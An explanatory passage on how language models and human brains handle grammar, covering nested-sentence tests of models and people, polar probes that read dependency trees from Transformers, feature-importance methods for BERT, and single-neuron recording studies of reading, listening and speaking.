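The details of the Milan experiment support the point about practice. The students began each session with 40 practice sentences covering every type in the experiment, and after every sentence they saw on screen whether they had answered correctly. They also knew to look for mistakes, while a language model given only the beginning of a sentence has no such instruction. Even with this help, the students only just beat chance on the hardest condition. The published error rates pool all the trials, so they don't show how the students did at first.

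A fair comparison would give people and models the same sentences, the same question and the same number of examples. It would also report accuracy on the first sentence, which shows what someone does with an unfamiliar structure, and accuracy after practice, which shows what they can learn. The GPT-2 result is still a sound finding about how those four models predicted verbs, but it is poor evidence for a general difference between Transformers and people.

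### Tests of newer models

Models from 2025 do far better on some of these sentences. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) gave the same questions to people and to 31 models in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*. One type of sentence had two nested clauses. An example is "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat", followed by the question "Who did the student like?" OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 answered 98% of these questions correctly, while people answered 32.3% correctly. Smaller models ranged from 20% for a one-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma to 88% for the largest Llama model.

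Here people and models had closer to equal practice. Each person did two practice items and one test sentence, and the examples in the models' prompts contained none of the difficult structures. But people saw each word for less than half a second, could not reread, and scored zero if they took more than five seconds to answer. The question was also always about the innermost clause, so the 98% is little evidence of performance on the middle verb, where the LSTMs did worst and theories of human reading predict the most difficulty.

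Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, asked about every noun in sentences with one to six nested clauses. Half of the sentences were plausible, and half described unlikely events, such as a mailman seating a waiter, so that a model couldn't guess who did what from general knowledge. They tested three models, each with and without a mode in which it writes out its reasoning first. These are the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the simplest questions, such as "What did the dog do?", in percent correct:

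| Nested clauses | Plausible | Implausible | Plausible, with reasoning | Implausible, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2 | 95.4 | 100.0 | 99.2 |
| 2 | 88.4 | 81.8 | 99.5 | 93.4 |
| 3 | 84.1 | 66.9 | 97.9 | 93.4 |
| 6 | 80.9 | 43.0 | 94.6 | 91.9 |

Without reasoning, Claude relied more on plausibility as the nesting got deeper. With reasoning, it almost stopped doing so on these questions. Accuracy was much lower on the hardest questions, at about 60% for six clauses even with reasoning. But those questions, which ask for things like "the consequence of the dog's involvement", measure more than the ability to follow nesting, since without reasoning Claude got only about half of them right with a single nested clause.

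Madhusudan and colleagues also tested 24 volunteers on sentences with up to four nested clauses. On plausible sentences, accuracy was 83% with one nested clause, 67% with two, 39% with three and 72% with four. Each figure comes from one sentence and three people, so the rise at four is probably noise. Still, people scored 67% on two nested clauses here and 32% in the study by Amouyal and colleagues, which suggests that the human benchmark depends heavily on the test.

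Stronger models have since replaced all of these, but the 2025 results still rule out the idea that Transformers in general can't handle nested sentences.

### Recursion and human thought

In *Symbols and mental programs* (2022), Dehaene, Lakretz and their co-authors argued much more broadly that a capacity for symbolic, recursive codes sets humans apart. For language, this would mean that a person who understands one clause inside another has a rule that could in principle apply again without limit.

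People don't apply the nesting rule without limit. Linguists usually explain this by separating competence (what a speaker knows) from performance (what a speaker can do with limited memory and attention). In a 1992 paper, which Lakretz and colleagues cite in the artificial-language study, Morten Christiansen argued for rejecting this distinction in both people and networks. If nobody follows more than two or three levels, a system that learned only two or three would explain people's behaviour just as well as an unlimited rule restricted by memory. Multiple nesting is also practically absent from speech, so ordinary language offers little evidence for the unlimited rule.

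The nested-sentence experiments now offer little support for the 2022 position. When only LSTMs and GPT-2 had been tested, it seemed that below-chance performance might distinguish networks from people. Claude has since scored 92% on implausible sentences with six nested clauses, well above what people manage in real time. But Claude wrote out its steps, which may be closer to a person working with pencil and paper than to ordinary reading. A more informative experiment would teach people a nested pattern at two levels, give them time, and test whether they can extend it to four or five, which the small recurrent networks could not do.

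Error rates can't show how a brain stores the grammatical number of a subject. In the 2020 review, Lakretz and colleagues turned the 2019 conjecture about the brain into more specific predictions. They expected long-range number signals in small areas high in the brain's language hierarchy, and short-range signals lower down or at both levels. They also expected areas that process syntax to stay active from a subject to its distant verb and to drive only the long-range signals. They did not expect to find a single "plural neuron" and estimated that one unit in the network could correspond to more than a million neurons.

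## Grammar in Transformer models and in human neurons

At the ENS, Lakretz and his colleagues turned from single grammatical features to the structure of whole sentences. Removing units one at a time works poorly for studying this, because a large Transformer has thousands of units in each layer and may spread a sentence's structure over many of them. The group has mostly used two other methods. One trains a simple model, called a *probe*, to read a property such as sentence structure from a network's activity. The other predicts the activity from a sentence's properties. Lakretz has since used the second method on neurons in the human brain.

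### Distance and direction

*A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2024) introduced a probe that reads a sentence's dependency tree. In this tree, each word except the main verb attaches to another word, and every link has a type. In "The cat chases the mouse", "cat" and "mouse" attach to "chases" as its subject and object, and each "the" attaches to its noun.

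At each layer, a Transformer represents every word as a long list of numbers, called a vector. In 2019 John Hewitt and Christopher Manning found a way to transform these vectors so that grammatically linked words lie close together. Their "structural probe" estimates the number of links between words i and j as

d(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the two vectors and B is a matrix that the probe learns from sentences with known trees. The distances show which words are linked but not how, so "The cat chases the mouse" and "The mouse chases the cat" look the same.

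The polar probe keeps this formula and adds direction. It assigns a link to the type c with the largest value of

|cos(B(hᵢ − hⱼ), V_c)|

where V_c is the average direction of links of type c. The cosine is 1 when two directions agree, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite, so its sign shows which of the two words hangs from the other. Training rewards the probe for getting the distances right, for giving links of the same type the same direction, and for keeping different types at right angles.

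In an invented three-dimensional example, a subject lies one step from its verb along the first axis, an object lies one step from its verb along the second, and "the" lies one step from its noun along the third.

| Word | Position |
|---|---|
| chases | (0, 0, 0) |
| cat | (1, 0, 0) |
| mouse | (0, 1, 0) |
| the (before "cat") | (1, 0, 1) |
| the (before "mouse") | (0, 1, 1) |

"Cat" and "chases" are one link apart, and the squared distance between them is 1. "Cat" and "mouse" are two links apart, with a squared distance of 1 + 1 = 2. In "The mouse chases the cat", the two nouns swap positions, so the distances stay the same, but the directions show which animal does the chasing.

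The example also shows that the probe's goals conflict, so no arrangement can meet them all exactly, even for this sentence. The two occurrences of "the" are four links apart in the tree, but the squared distance between them is only 2, because their steps along the third axis cancel out. The probe still recovers the correct tree, because the four pairs of linked words are the closest together.

Diego-Simón and his colleagues trained the probe on about 12,000 English sentences from sources such as blogs, emails and reviews, which linguists had annotated by hand. They tested whether links of the same type pointed the same way, where chance is 50%. The polar probe scored 95%, the structural probe 74%, and the models' raw activity 80%. A polar probe trained on a network with random weights scored 50%, so the information comes from what the language model has learned. The two probes were about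 equally good at finding which words were linked. When the type and direction of a link also had to be right, the polar probe did nearly twice as well as the structural probe across the layers of Meta's Llama 2. At the best layer, the polar probe correctly identified links, with their type and direction, 63% of the time in Llama 2 and 70% in BERT-large, an older Transformer from Google.

The near doubling exaggerates the improvement, because nobody had trained the structural probe to tell types apart. The gap between 95% and 80% is a better measure of what the new probe adds. Another group's more complicated probe had already reached similar accuracy, so the main advance is the simplicity of the code. The code needs only about 128 dimensions, far fewer than a layer has units. At least for the kind of sentences people write online, this is relevant to Paul Smolensky's worry that storing sentence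 structure would take an enormous number of neurons.

The researchers also used 100 sentences based on the nested ones from the Italian study, such as "The book that the boy besides the car reads fascinates my teacher". The words of the main clause had almost the same positions with or without the nested material, although the evidence for this is mainly a two-dimensional plot. Unlike the 2019 ablations, none of these tests changed the model's activity to see whether its predictions changed, so they show that a simple probe can read the tree but not whether the model uses it.

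The same geometry also works for some relations of meaning. *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026) used distance to recover whether two entities described in a text are related, and direction to recover the type of relation. The geometry cannot accurately represent some networks of relations, such as those in which many things relate to many others.

### Where the probes fail

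Probes that do well on average over web text can still fail on harder sentences. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025), Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues tested the structural and polar probes on web text and 80,000 generated sentences, and found several weaknesses.

The first is distance. In sentences like "The mouse quickly and silently moves", accuracy on the link between subject and verb fell by about 40 percentage points once the verb was three words away. These sentences have no second noun, so an attractor can't be the cause. The polar probe's accuracy fell more slowly than the structural probe's, perhaps because learning the types of links made it rely less on how close the words are.

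Nesting depth was a separate problem. In "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", the innermost subject and verb, "fox" and "protects", are next to each other, but accuracy on the innermost pair still fell as the nesting got deeper. The probes did no better on that pair than the raw activity.

In sentences with an attractor, such as "The mouse by the cat moves", the probes also tended to attach the verb to the nearer noun. They did worse when both nouns had the same number, probably because the verb's form then doesn't show which noun is its subject. This is the reverse of the usual pattern in agreement errors.

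A word's predictability had little effect on the probes' performance. This is encouraging, because a probe that detected only familiar word combinations should do worse on surprising ones. Despite the probes' weaknesses, using them to find links was far more accurate overall than using the raw activity.

When a probe fails to detect a distant link, the model may still represent it in a form that a probe trained on ordinary web text misses. The drop in accuracy with distance also differs between types of link, which a single score for "syntax" would hide. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) found that types with similar properties in linguistic theory show similar drops, which suggests that the model may handle different groups of links by different mechanisms.

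### Which features shape a network's activity

Probes also can't show where a feature matters most when they succeed on every layer. In the standard version of BERT, a simple classifier could read the main grammatical features almost perfectly from all twelve layers. In *Metric-Learning Encoding Models Identify Processing Profiles of Linguistic Features in BERT's Representations*, Jalouzot, Sobczyk and colleagues (2024) therefore used features to predict how far apart two sentences are in the network's representations.

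The method is close to the one Lakretz had used for phonemes in Tel Aviv, with sentences instead of speech sounds and network activity instead of listeners' mistakes. In its simplest form, it again adds up the weights of the features on which two sentences differ to predict the squared distance between them. Suppose the squared distance in the network is 2 between "He smiles" and "He smiled", and 5 between "He smiles" and "She smiled". If tense and gender are the only features, their weights are 2 and 3. With hundreds of sentences, no set of weights fits every pair, so an algorithm finds the non-negative weights that minimize the squared errors plus a penalty on large weights. To measure a feature's importance, the researchers shuffle its values and see how much worse the fitted weights predict distances between new sentences.

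They tested BERT on four sets of generated sentences. In the set of very short sentences, the difference between a question and a statement mattered most in every layer. The type of subject ("he" or "the boy") came next, followed by tense and then person ("he" or "I"). The importance of tense peaked at layer 5, and person became significant only from layer 7. The order was the same in 25 other copies of BERT with different random starting values. In an untrained copy, the importance of each feature hardly changed from layer to layer.

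The largest change involved sentence structure. In "The woman who sees the princess admires the actress", the relative clause interrupts the main clause, while in "The woman sees the princess who the actress admires" it comes at the end. This difference hardly mattered in the early layers, but its importance rose about a thousandfold around layer 5. By layer 7 the sentences formed nested clusters, grouped first by whether the subject was singular or plural, then by the position of the relative clause, then by the verb.

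Jalouzot and colleagues also fitted the method to one unit at a time. A model of the whole layer predicted distances better than a model of a typical unit, so some of the information is spread across units. But a few units did almost as well as the whole layer, and many units specialised. In a shorter 2025 version of the paper, the 768 units of layer 5 fell into six groups. All 258 units in the largest group responded mainly to the difference between questions and statements, and 130 of the 136 units in another responded mainly to tense. The shorter version describes specialised groups in every layer, but the longer one reports that only the question group remained from layer 6 on.

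None of the six groups specialised in grammatical number, but this does not necessarily contradict the 2019 result. The researchers measured a summary of the whole sentence, whereas the LSTM's number units matter when the network has to predict a verb. A feature can also be essential to a network without having much effect on the distance between its representations of sentences. The LSTM had so few long-range number units that a change in them might barely affect that distance. The method shows which differences between sentences affect a network's activity most, but finding out which ones the network depends on requires changing that activity.

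The method can also be used to compare networks. *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?* (Salle, Jalouzot and colleagues, 2024) found that part of speech dominated most layers of BERT and GPT-2, while Mamba, a newer design that carries a running state from word to word, gave much more weight to a word's position from about its tenth layer. In a later version covering 43 models, Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues found that a model's release date and family predicted which features were important in it, and that architecture added little. Even in the middle layers, predicted and actual distances correlated only moderately (0.5 to 0.7), so the chosen features leave out much of what organises these models.

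### Recording from neurons during reading and listening

Testing the conjecture that the brain has its own number units called for recordings from single neurons. In *Modality-Specific and Amodal Language Processing by Single Neurons*, Lakretz, Friedmann and colleagues (2026) cite the LSTM results as a reason to expect that brain scans could miss such a code, because scans average over huge numbers of cells. With the neurosurgeon Itzhak Fried at UCLA, they recorded more than 1,000 neurons in 21 epilepsy patients. Doctors had placed the electrodes where they were medically needed, and most of the fine wires were in the medial temporal lobe, a region better known for memory than for grammar.

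Each patient read a set of 152 English sentences three times, with a new word every half second, and heard it three times. The sentences were two to five words long, and many formed pairs that differed in one feature, such as number ("He smiles" and "They smile") or tense ("He smiles" and "He smiled"). The patients also had to press a button whenever a word was related to food, which was meant to keep their attention on meaning.

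For each neuron, the researchers built one statistical model for reading and another for listening. Each model predicts the neuron's firing at time t from the features of the words or sounds just before it:

y(t) = Σₖ Σ_τ wₖ(τ) xₖ(t − τ)

Here xₖ(t − τ) is the value of feature k a short time τ earlier, and wₖ(τ) is how strongly that feature affects firing after that delay. For grammatical number, x is +1 for a singular word, −1 for a plural one and 0 where number doesn't apply. There were more than 90 features, including letters or speech sounds, word frequency, position, meaning and syntax. A model's score is the correlation between its predictions and the neuron's actual firing on data not used to fit the model.

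To find out which features mattered, the researchers removed a feature or group of features, refitted the model and measured how much the score dropped. For example, if the score fell from 0.30 to 0.18 without letters but only to 0.29 without syntax, the neuron would appear to respond mainly to letters. Lakretz and his colleagues also call this ablation, but it removes a column of data, whereas the 2019 ablations switched off part of the network. Removing features shows which ones help to predict a neuron's firing, but it can't show what the brain does with that neuron.

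Some neurons in the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, fired about 170 milliseconds after each written word but did not fire during speech. One neuron in the left hemisphere responded to "w" in the middle or at the end of a word, as in "flowers", but not at the beginning, as in "will". The left hemisphere receives the right half of the visual field, where the later letters of a word fall, which may explain the preference. Another neuron, in the right hemisphere, responded to letters with forked shapes, such as "k" and "y".

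Neurons in the auditory regions showed the opposite pattern and were mostly silent during reading. One responded to the "sh" in "she" and the similar sound at the start of "jam", and another to the "oy" in "boy".

A few neurons further along the language network responded to both writing and speech. The paper shows five examples from two patients. Some were in the middle temporal gyrus, and the others were in either the insula or the nearby inferior frontal gyrus; the paper's text and caption differ on which. One neuron fired slightly more for questions than for statements, whether the patient read or heard them. The distinction between questions and statements also had the largest effect in BERT. But no neuron was strongly selective for a single high-level feature such as number or tense. Lakretz and his colleagues suggest that the brain may use specialised cells for letters and sounds but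 spread syntax over many cells.

### The reviewers' objections

The journal eLife published the study in June 2026 as an unrevised preprint with its reviews. In their assessment, the editors called the data "a valuable resource" and the evidence for the central claims "currently incomplete".

The three anonymous reviewers of *Modality-Specific and Amodal Language Processing by Single Neurons* mainly objected that its argument relied on too few neurons. In the public reviews, one called the paper "largely anecdotal" because most results came from a handful of hand-picked cells. Another pointed out that the researchers had not corrected for the number of neurons and features they tested. This problem is serious because 1,000 neurons and 92 features make 92,000 combinations, and a 5% threshold would pick out about 4,600 of them even if no neuron responded to any feature.

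The neuron for "w", for example, might respond to word length or frequency, because "w" often begins short, common words such as "who" and "which". Reviewers also wanted a stricter test of the neurons that responded to both writing and speech, because firing in both cases doesn't show that a neuron represents the same thing in both. A better test would fit the model to a neuron's firing during reading and check whether it predicts firing during listening.

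The contrast between reading and listening neurons is the most convincing result, because it is visible in the raw firing of many cells and doesn't depend on the statistical models. The failure to find neurons for grammar is much weaker evidence. Few electrodes were in the relevant regions, and one reviewer noted that the researchers had barely used the matched pairs of sentences, which were the most direct way to look for number or tense. The sentences had at most five words, too few for much of a long-range dependency, so the study could hardly have found the brain's equivalent of unit 776.

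In their reply, Lakretz and his colleagues accepted the recommendations. They promised corrected counts of responsive neurons in each region and the test across reading and listening. They will also compare neurons' responses to the final "s" sound when it marks a plural, when it marks a verb, and when it is just part of a word such as "pass". This would help distinguish neurons that respond to grammatical number from neurons that respond to the sound.

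### Another study finds neurons tuned to grammar

Two weeks later, *Nature* published a study with a different result, *Mapping the neuronal building blocks of human language with language models* (2026). Jing Cai, Ziv Williams and colleagues at Massachusetts General Hospital recorded neurons while patients talked freely. Firing just before the patients spoke predicted many properties of what they were about to say, according to the US National Institutes of Health announcement, *Researchers discover single-cell brain activity that underlies human speech* (2026).

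Dolan (2026) gives the proportions in a news report, *Neuroscience breakthrough uses AI to uncover the cellular building blocks of human speech*. About 9% of the neurons responded more strongly to certain parts of speech, such as nouns or verbs. About 10% distinguished grammatical roles, such as subject and object, and 16% tracked how deeply a word was embedded in the sentence. Only about 2% responded to both grammar and meaning.

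| | Lakretz and colleagues | Cai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 21 | 8 |
| Neurons | more than 1,000 | 579 |
| Task | reading and listening | speaking |
| Material | 152 prepared sentences of two to five words | 1,895 spontaneous sentences, 10,460 words |
| Recording sites | mostly the medial temporal lobe | frontal and temporal cortex |
| Grammar | no neuron strongly selective for one high-level feature | about 9% to 16% of neurons tuned to each of several features |

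The two results are compatible because Cai's team counted neurons whose firing varied with a feature, while Lakretz's team reported no neurons that responded strongly to one high-level feature and little else. A neuron with a modest preference for verbs could count in the first study but not the second. Cai's team also recorded in more promising places and had far more varied sentences. Speaking may also involve different neurons from listening. According to Mass General Brigham's *Researchers Find Individual Neurons That Capture the Building Blocks of Human Speech* (2026), the signals appeared up to a second before a word, when a speaker is still planning it.

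In free conversation, deeply embedded words tend to come late in a sentence, and nouns and verbs differ from other words in length and frequency, so a neuron that tracks position, length or frequency can appear to track grammar. Prepared sentences can avoid this problem. Dolan reports that when Cai's team swapped sentences or replaced words with meaningless ones, their models could no longer predict the neurons' firing. These controls support the claim that the neurons track context but, unlike the 2019 study, they don't separate a word's depth from its position.

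If the 2% figure holds up, it could help explain Pasquiou's brain scans, in which models of grammar and models of meaning both fitted most of the cortex. Separate cells for grammar and meaning could be close together in the same region, and a scanner would combine their signals. Cai's results also weaken the suggestion that syntax is too spread out to detect in single neurons. They are not evidence for number units like those in the LSTM, because none of the reported categories is grammatical number and nobody has tested whether such a neuron retains a subject's number until a distant verb.
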